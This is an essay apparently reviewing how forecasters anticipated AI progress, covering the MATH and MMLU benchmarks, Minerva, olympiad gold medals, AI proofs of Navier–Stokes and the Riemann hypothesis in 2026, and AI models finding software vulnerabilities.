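The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely. That should happen on about one question in ten, but it happened on two of the four.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each prediction. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, without limiting its range. Samotsvety put the chance of beating 50% on MATH by 2026 at only about one in four. According to Planned Obsolescence, Steinhardt was unsure in 2021 whether even the top of his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. His student Alexander Wei predicted 30% by July 2025 and thought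 everyone else was too optimistic.

Forecasters could see months in advance that their MMLU forecast was too low. DeepMind's model Gopher scored 60% in December 2021, already above the forecast for June 2022, and its successor Chinchilla scored 67.5% in March 2022. On MATH, the best published score stayed at 6.9% until one day before the deadline, when Google published a paper on a model called Minerva. If Google had waited two more days, the official result would have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 13% would have looked too high.

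### How Minerva worked

Google made Minerva by taking PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that it had described in April 2022, and training it further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explain in *Minerva* that cleaning web text usually removes many mathematical symbols, so their team processed the pages in a way that kept them.

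Minerva received four worked solutions to other problems, then wrote its own solution step by step. It repeated this many times with some randomness, and the answer it reached most often became its final answer. This majority vote helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually few to get it right. Even if the model finds the right answer in only a third of its attempts, that answer will win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered.

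*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, shows how much each part contributed. PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH without the extra training and 33.6% with it, and voting raised the score to 50.3%. Size mattered less. A version with 62 billion parameters, about a third as many as GPT-3, scored 43%, although the trend from 2021 had implied that even 40% would take 10<sup>35</sup> parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues had been right that this would take new methods, but researchers found them in only about 16 months.

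The researchers also checked whether Minerva had memorised the answers. They searched its web training data for the 100 problems it seemed most likely to have memorised and found none in the most similar passages. Changing the wording or the numbers in 20 other problems made no clear difference to its accuracy. In a sample of correct answers from the 62-billion-parameter version, about 8% rested on faulty reasoning. Together, these results suggest the jump was mostly genuine.

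Almost every part of the method was already public. In late 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues reported in *Show Your Work* that language models became much better at long calculations when they wrote down the intermediate steps. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to get this effect from a large model. In March 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues proposed the majority vote in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*.

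| Ingredient | When it became public | Lead time to Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on mathematical text | March 2021 | Almost 16 months |
| Writing out intermediate steps | Late 2021 | 7 months |
| Worked examples in the prompt | January 2022 | 5 months |
| Majority vote | March 2022 | 3 months |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Just under 3 months |

All of this work except the first item came from Google, and *Show Your Work* had at least four authors who later worked on Minerva.

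### Whether anyone could have predicted 50%

Probably nobody could have foreseen the jump in August 2021, when the forecasters answered. Only the first ingredient in the table, extra training on mathematics, was public, and Hendrycks and colleagues had tested it only on small models. They reported that it made a model as accurate as one 130 times larger, but both models solved only between 5% and 6% of the problems. The best evidence on step-by-step answers suggested that they reduced accuracy.

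Still, the forecasters could have been less confident. Scores on a new test often rise sharply in the first year or so, once people start working on it. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a program can guess the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7% to 49% within a year. This is a single precedent identified in hindsight, so it couldn't have justified forecasting a score of 50%. But it suggests that calling any score above 20% extremely unlikely was rash.

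A forecaster who looked again in May 2022 could have done much better. The unpublished score of about 20% in the Minerva paper came from davinci-002, a model OpenAI already offered to the public. Google tested it and got 19.1%. Anyone with an OpenAI account could have tested it on 100 random problems, with a 95% chance of getting a score within about eight points of Google's. The test would have taken an afternoon or so and required no inside information.

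The next step would have been to allow for voting. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model that solved 17% of a set of grade-school problems solved 28% with a majority vote, or about 1.6 times as many. If voting had helped davinci-002 by the same proportion, its score on MATH would have been about 31%. This is a rough guess, because MATH is much harder than grade-school arithmetic, but voting turned out to multiply the scores of the three versions of Minerva by 1.5 to 1.8.

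The remaining ingredient was training such a large model on so much mathematics, which nearly quadrupled PaLM's score. Nobody outside Google could have quantified that effect beforehand, because no one had published it. A forecaster in May 2022 could therefore have defended a central estimate of about 30% and treated 50% as quite possible, as long as somebody published a serious attempt in time. The central estimate would still have been too low, but by 20 points instead of 37.

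Another sign that models might be good at mathematics came in December 2021, when *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems* reported that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had solved 81% of a sample of university mathematics questions by writing programs that calculated the answers. People were right to be cautious about this result, since a program can often find the answer to a contest problem by trying many possibilities. But Codex must have interpreted many of the questions correctly, which is part of solving them.

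### Forecasts made after the first surprise

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, with medians of 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU. The results were 69.6% and 86.4%, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*).

*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a one-hour exercise in which Steinhardt and his research group listed what had made Minerva work and estimated how much improving each part could raise the score. They thought a better method than majority voting could easily add 8 points, more training on mathematics about 5, and better prompting 3 to 5. Steinhardt compared the total with the usual pattern of progress on other tests and allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. He then raised his forecast a little, partly because he had forecast too low before.

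He made a similar calculation for MMLU. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics questions, scoring 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9%. These made up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model as good as Minerva on those subjects and as good as Chinchilla on the rest would therefore score

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%.

At the time, the median Hypermind forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was only 72.5%. The forecasters had just seen MMLU scores rise much faster than they expected, yet their median was below what two existing models could have achieved together. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far outside their range.

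In another forecasting tournament that summer, superforecasters at first put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, less than five points above Minerva's existing score. Steinhardt thinks they hadn't taken Minerva into account, as it came out close to their deadline. They raised their forecasts in a later round.

Steinhardt's success suggests that it helps to break a jump into its causes and ask which of them will continue. He was also right about most of the causes, although he forgot that larger models usually train on more data. But he warns that two forecasts are very little evidence. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, both results would land in the middle half of the predicted range only a quarter of the time, so he was probably a bit lucky. His year was also easier to predict, because the best MATH score rose by 19 points, compared with 43 the year before, and people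 following the field already knew the basic method.

### From MATH to the International Mathematical Olympiad

MATH soon stopped being difficult. The best score was 94.8% by January 2025, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). The Hypermind forecasters had expected 52% by the middle of that year. People interested in mathematical ability turned to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where teenagers solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. They must write full proofs, and human graders mark each one out of seven points. About 8% of contestants win gold.

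The first major sign of progress on olympiad problems was AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system from January 2024 that could solve hard geometry problems but no other kind. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. In three of the ten years before the 2025 contest, four complete solutions would have been enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *What Will the IMO Tell Us About AI Math Capabilities* (2025).

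But AlphaProof had several days to work, and it wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. It solved the hardest problem through a long, tedious analysis of separate cases, and failed both problems in combinatorics, which usually demand more original ideas. People could reasonably doubt that a general-purpose language model could do the same in the time allowed.

The reasoning models of late 2024 were general-purpose. In September, OpenAI's o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the olympiad, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* Each answer on that exam, the AIME, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the score didn't show whether o1 could write a proof. By July 2025, the best released language models could solve two of the six problems from the US olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO. Google had announced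 that Deep Think, an unreleased version of Gemini, had solved another one.

On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that month's IMO, scoring 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Two days later, DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Deep Think. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's model with the specialised systems that won silver the year before.

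| Precursor | When it became public | Lead time to gold | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | January 2024 | 18 months | Every subject except geometry |
| Silver-level score | July 2024 | 12 months | Combinatorics, speed, and whether a general-purpose model could do it |
| o1's score on the AIME | September 2024 | 10 months | Whether it could write proofs |
| Two or three problems from the US olympiad | By early July 2025 | Weeks | Harder problems |

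The warnings became clearer as the 2025 contest approached. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI published an analysis that gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if DeepMind released its results. By then, someone who had followed the earlier signs would have considered gold likely.

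Most people apparently didn't expect AI to win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that prediction markets had put a low probability on this. The Epoch AI analysis was right about the medal but expected a different kind of system to win it. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance of something more impressive, meaning a truly creative solution or an answer to problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Both language models solved problem 3.

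OpenAI's staff had somewhat better information, but only for a short time. Its team of three began working on the olympiad only a few months before the contest, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* One of them was Alexander Wei, the student who had predicted 30% on MATH. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he recalls that a colleague asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would win gold, and that he thought 2025 was very unlikely.

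The scores are not perfectly comparable with the students' scores. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a contestant could do far better with, for example, helpful hints or the chance to submit only the best of several attempts. He declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been disclosed before the competition. DeepMind gave its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to past problems. But the olympiad's own graders marked its proofs, and both models worked within the students' time limit. Most people would score close to zero even with all the advantages Tao listed except internet access and proof-checking software.

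### Why the first lesson did not carry over

The 2022 tournament took place after Minerva, so its participants could learn from that surprise. The AI experts did learn something about MATH, since their median forecast for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's. Yet the tournament's domain experts gave olympiad gold by 2025 a chance of less than one in ten. Progress from 50% to 80% on a short-answer test was easier to foresee than a model learning to write long proofs, because in 2022 there was no published method for teaching a model to write them.

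Forecasters could have tried to compare the tests by how long a top human needs per problem. After the contest, Wei noted that this is about one minute for MATH, ten for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. A forecaster using this scale in September 2024, when o1 did well on the AIME, might have expected the next tenfold step to take as long as the last one. If the last step began with Minerva's 50% on MATH in June 2022, it took 27 months, which would put olympiad gold in December 2026. If it began in August 2023, when GPT-4 reached 84% on MATH with the help of code, it took 13 months, which would put gold in October 2025.

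The second forecast would have been only three months too late, and it is arguably the fairer comparison, because o1's score on the AIME was also about 83%. But it includes a result that depended on running code, which many people would have excluded. Both starting points would have seemed reasonable in 2024, and they give dates 14 months apart.

Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years, which is a reason not to read too much into the gold medals. On those grounds, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog on July 21, 2025.

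## Open problems in mathematics, 2025–2026

Litt was no more pessimistic than most forecasters in 2025. When they discussed AI and hard mathematics, they usually used the Millennium Prize Problems as a yardstick. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between September and November 2026, AI solved two others: the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of the prime numbers, and the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down.

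### What forecasters expected

Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter putting the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

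The 2027 figure depends on what counts as a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only once the Clay institute accepts it, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only helped, five specialists would also have to agree that its part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. A "yes" by the end of 2027 therefore needed a published solution by the end of 2025. Mayland put the chance at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

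The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 cannot count before September 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland's 2% forecast will then look excellent, even though AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks for a date and sets different conditions. The AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof, but there is no two-year wait. With 17 forecasters, the median was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. The median was August 2035 with 18 forecasters and June 2035 with 20. In a group that small, one or two people joining or leaving could explain the differences.

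Expectations for the Riemann hypothesis itself were lower still. By November 2025, forecasters put the chance at 38% on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Related forecasts on the site predicted that the next Millennium Prize Problem would be solved in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059.

Many of the LEAP experts with high estimates cited Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Experts with low estimates mostly ignored or dismissed the remark, and one cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Mayland said the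 biggest factor in his forecast was his judgement of Hassabis.

Hassabis was right about the problem and only about two months too early, although OpenAI solved it rather than DeepMind. His remark was a public warning 20 months ahead, but he had an interest in making it, and outsiders could not check it.

### From lesser problems to Navier–Stokes

OpenAI made the first announcement in October 2025, wrongly saying that a model had solved ten open problems from the large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the archive of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*. By January 2026, the archive listed several formerly open problems as solved, with some credit to AI, according to Storyboard18. These successes were real, but Erdős's problems vary widely in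 difficulty, and few people had seriously tried some of them.

In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians who set them found the answers.

AI first solved a famous open problem in May. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than he conjectured, and nine mathematicians, including Bloom, verified the disproof. A disproof needs only a counterexample, so a sceptic could still doubt that AI would be as good at proving general statements.

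That doubt became harder to maintain on August 1, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions and new bounds for ten problems whose main results had not advanced in at least a decade. For example, the model proved that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central open question in group theory. Finding all ten results would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices for an existing model.

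A result about the Riemann hypothesis followed later in August. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) that lie within a certain vertical strip. These zeros determine how the primes are spaced, and the hypothesis states that they all lie exactly on the strip's centre line. A staff member at Anthropic who is not a mathematician told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving this. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Encouraged to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%.

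Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. That was reasonable, because the percentage is a limit over infinitely many zeros, and even a proof that 100% of them lie on the line would allow exceptions.

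The size of the attempt was a better clue to what AI could soon do than its result. Claude had used 31 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents would use about 130 billion, more than 4,000 times as many, to solve Navier–Stokes. Claude's small attempt had improved on decades of specialist work, even though the person running it was not a mathematician and mostly advised it to "keep going". Its failure to prove the hypothesis was weak evidence of what a large attempt could do.

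The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The prize problem asks whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly in three dimensions can reach unlimited speed in finite time, which real fluids cannot do. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that the equations allow it, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

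People who worked on fluid equations had seen the problem become more approachable. In 2013, two mathematicians derived a convincing breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, but it needed the walls of a cylinder. By 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a breakdown without computer simulations, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions to make one that broke down. The force acting on their fluid was messy, but the prize version requires a smooth one, so a specialist could have named the main remaining obstacle three years ahead.

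DeepMind had been taking a different approach. An abstract in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* describes its computer search for unstable singularities, which are breakdowns that the slightest disturbance prevents. Some LEAP experts had also thought Navier–Stokes suited AI because computers could explore it numerically. They chose the right problem, but the proof that settled it was analytic, like the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

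OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems at once, along with some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents. At intervals, the staff used another program to pass each group's most useful ideas to the others. The proof came 88 hours after the start and cost several million dollars.

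### From October 6 to November 20

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the papers fully solved 63% of these problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples. OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs and repair 14 others, which is normal for research mathematics. Almost every result came from one agent with one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so AI no longer needed 10,000 agents to solve an open problem, at least one easier than Navier–Stokes. Leech and colleagues put the average cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

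The most striking paper proved a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all zeros of the zeta function in the strip with real part between 0 and 1 have real part ½. The paper proved that none of these zeros has real part above ⅞ or, by symmetry, below ⅛. This rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip, whereas earlier results had ruled them out only in a sliver at each edge that narrows with height. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that the result stunned leading mathematicians.

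On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the broader generalized Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof, but this one was written in 17 million lines of Lean. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that the Lean community confirmed it the next day.

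| Precursor | When it became public | Model | Lead time to Navier–Stokes | Lead time to the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several Erdős problems | January 2026 | Several, from Google and OpenAI | About 8 months | About 10 months |
| First Proof attempts | February 20 | Unreleased (OpenAI) | 6½ months | 9 months |
| Unit-distance disproof | May | Unreleased (OpenAI) | About 4 months | About 6 months |
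| Ten long-open problems | August 1 | Unreleased at the time (OpenAI) | 5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 67.2% of zeros on the line | August | Unreleased (Anthropic) | About a month | About 3 months |
| Navier–Stokes | September 8 | Unreleased (OpenAI) | None | 10 weeks |
| 372 problems, including the weakened Riemann hypothesis | October 6 | Unreleased (OpenAI) | None | 6 weeks |

### Why the last step still surprised people

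In the table, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like the result of steady progress that gave ten months of public warning. Forecasters did notice the progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus forecast for the hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July and had moved to 2035 by mid-November. He adds that many users don't keep their answers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

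The mathematician Olle Häggström had followed the earlier results closely and had called October 6 arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. Yet he wrote in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that the proof six weeks later was "a huge surprise" to most people, himself included. About a month before the proof, Terence Tao told an interviewer that mathematics was entering an "industrial era", according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), but by Häggström's account, Tao suggested at about the same time that the Riemann hypothesis might be solved in 2050.

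A forecaster can see where a field is heading and still be astonished by the next result. Suppose that on October 6 a forecaster thought the hypothesis had an even chance of being proved within nine years, with the same chance in each month. The chance of a proof by November 20, 45 days later, would then have been about 1%. If the October results had persuaded the forecaster to cut the nine years to two, a drastic revision, the chance would still have been only 4%. Nothing public justified thinking that a proof by November 20 was more likely than not.

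Claude's estimate was lower than any of these. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked about an effort to prove the hypothesis within 40 days, Claude put the chance of success at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". At that rate, held constant, it would take about 150 years to reach an even chance of success. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as a sign that the proof might already exist.

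The earlier results did not show how hard the remaining problem was. Go programs and people had ratings on a shared scale, and people had already solved every problem in the MATH test. Nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis, so there was no scale on which to place its difficulty. Even the October result, a weakened version of the hypothesis, was hard to interpret. It implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>, while the full hypothesis lowers this limit to roughly *x*<sup>1/2</sup>. For *x* = 10<sup>16</sup>, those limits are about 100 trillion and 100 million, so the limit from the October result is a million times larger.

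Specialists could still have read the proof of the weakened version as a sign that a full proof was near. Frank Calegari, a number theorist quoted by Leech and colleagues, said that no one had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. If the weakened version had seemed about as hard as the full one, its proof should have made people think a full proof was much more likely to come soon. But it also showed that mathematicians' sense of which results went together was unreliable, which made it harder to predict what would come next.

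The solved problems were also a selected set. OpenAI's model had solved 372 of about 4,000 problems (9%) in October, and the company had concentrated on Navier–Stokes in September because it had begun to look easiest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, accepts that until November people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis ended that argument, because for decades people had named it in advance as the test.

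Others suggested afterwards that the hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström dismisses this as mostly a way of avoiding an uncomfortable conclusion. It at least partly explains why the forecasts failed, since a forecaster has to estimate both how good AI will be and how hard the problem is. But it is no reason to expect the next problem to take longer, because if experts overestimated the difficulty of the problem they had studied most, they may well have overestimated the difficulty of others.

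The October 6 release may also have contributed directly to the proof. Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement that day about a "Stepanov determinant". The mathematician Sergei Stepanov had found a way to prove a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge describes his own argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method. A specialist might have recognized a promising idea in the announcement, as Alpöge did. He and Claude had proved the generalized hypothesis by November 16, but Claude had to invent much of the argument connecting that idea to the proof, and Alpöge says it "far outpaced" him near the end.

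Forecasters then seem to have overcorrected, as they had after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. P versus NP, one of the remaining Millennium problems, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, traders on a prediction market raised the implied chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the new figure was an overreaction.

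### What unreleased models hid

Before Minerva, anyone with an OpenAI account could have tested a public model on MATH and found that it scored far above the published record. In 2026, outsiders could not run a similar test, because nearly every major result came from a model they could not use. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the ten results of August 1 came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September. Outsiders therefore could not test Astra until five weeks after those results. By then it was already out of date, since the Navier–Stokes proof, announced at almost the same time as Astra's release, came from an internal model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable".

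OpenAI had been training that model only since August 28. The public learned about the model and the proof on the same morning. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's staff could see a sudden improvement on their mathematical tests. If OpenAI had released the model before trying it on the Millennium problems, outsiders would have had the model itself as a precursor.

The results themselves did not stay secret for long.

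| Result | Found | Made public | Time known only to insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui | October 2015 | January 27, 2016 | About 3½ months |
| Euler equations with a smooth force | August 15, 2026 | September 7 | 23 days |
| Navier–Stokes | September 5 | September 8 | 3 days |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | November 16 | November 20 | 4 days |

The Euler result was the most informative private warning sign. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with help from language models. Progress was slow until August 15, when they proved that the Euler equations break down, a key step towards Navier–Stokes, according to Scientific American. They had a version checked in Lean by August 22 and were planning a more readable paper. Anyone who knew of this in August had more than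 three weeks' warning that Navier–Stokes might be solved, while the public had about 12 hours.

OpenAI's staff had a week's warning, which came from a false rumour. On September 1 they heard that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they started their own attempt partly to see whether their model could do the same. They later realized that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved neither problem. OpenAI says that nobody there saw the pair's work before its release. But it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The pair rushed out three papers when word of their progress reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster himself called one of them "AI slop".

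Such competition probably shortened the time companies kept results secret. DeepMind could keep quiet about AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui for months while *Nature* prepared its paper, because no rival was close. In 2026, a company that waited for a journal could expect someone else to publish first, and it could use Lean to show within hours that a proof was correct. The public benefited because it heard about each result within weeks at most. But publishing results faster does little to help people predict what the next model will be able to do.

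Access to the models did not give insiders much foresight about the Riemann hypothesis, either. Anthropic's staff had watched Claude attempt it in August and did not think its technique would lead to a proof. They knew more than outsiders about how quickly their models were improving but had no better way to measure how hard the problem was. The software writer Patrick McKenzie said he had placed no bets on P versus NP, partly because he doubted that his "whisper network" was better than that of the people he would be betting against.

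## Finding flaws in software, 2024–2026

In mathematics, outsiders usually heard about an AI company's results before they could try the model that produced them. The same thing happened in computer security in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic thought it too dangerous to release. But outsiders in security could also look at existing products, because several companies were already using AI systems commercially to find software flaws. The case therefore tests whether niche deployment gives better warning than research papers do.

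A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker crash a program, steal data or take control of a computer. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, and outsiders had much more warning of AI's progress in the first than in the second.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's staff put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave Mythos a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found almost all of the flaws without further human help. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000.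 One flaw they found was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers. In 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, their severity rating matched Claude's exactly. Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic was keeping the details secret until maintainers fixed them.

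Anthropic restricted Mythos largely because it could also build exploits, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). In one test, Mythos turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so they could fix their software before such models became common.

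OpenAI was already finalising a model similar to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### Who was surprised, and by how much

The clearest record of a beaten expectation comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In November 2025, it estimated that these skills were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* simulations. Forecasters had also been too cautious about Cybench,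 a set of security-contest problems, in 2025, as Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

Anthropic may have been surprised too. It had not trained Mythos specifically to build exploits, and a month before the announcement it had written that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The public got a few days' notice from a leak. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on March 29 that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials about the model.

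Others in the field saw little to be surprised by. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review of the dispute by a penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses).

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. But it is most of a doubling when skills double every eight months, and it is longer than the two-month head start defenders had over the public.

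In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos did not break the trend given its size and the time since earlier models, although the renewed growth in size was itself a break. Brundage had made a similar point about AlphaGo's hardware.

Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was than older models at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations reported serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on them.

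### What was public before Mythos

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair software flaws by themselves. DARPA (2024) announced that the systems at the August 2024 semifinal found 22 flaws planted by the organisers and one real flaw in the database program SQLite. The 22 were 37% of all the planted flaws.

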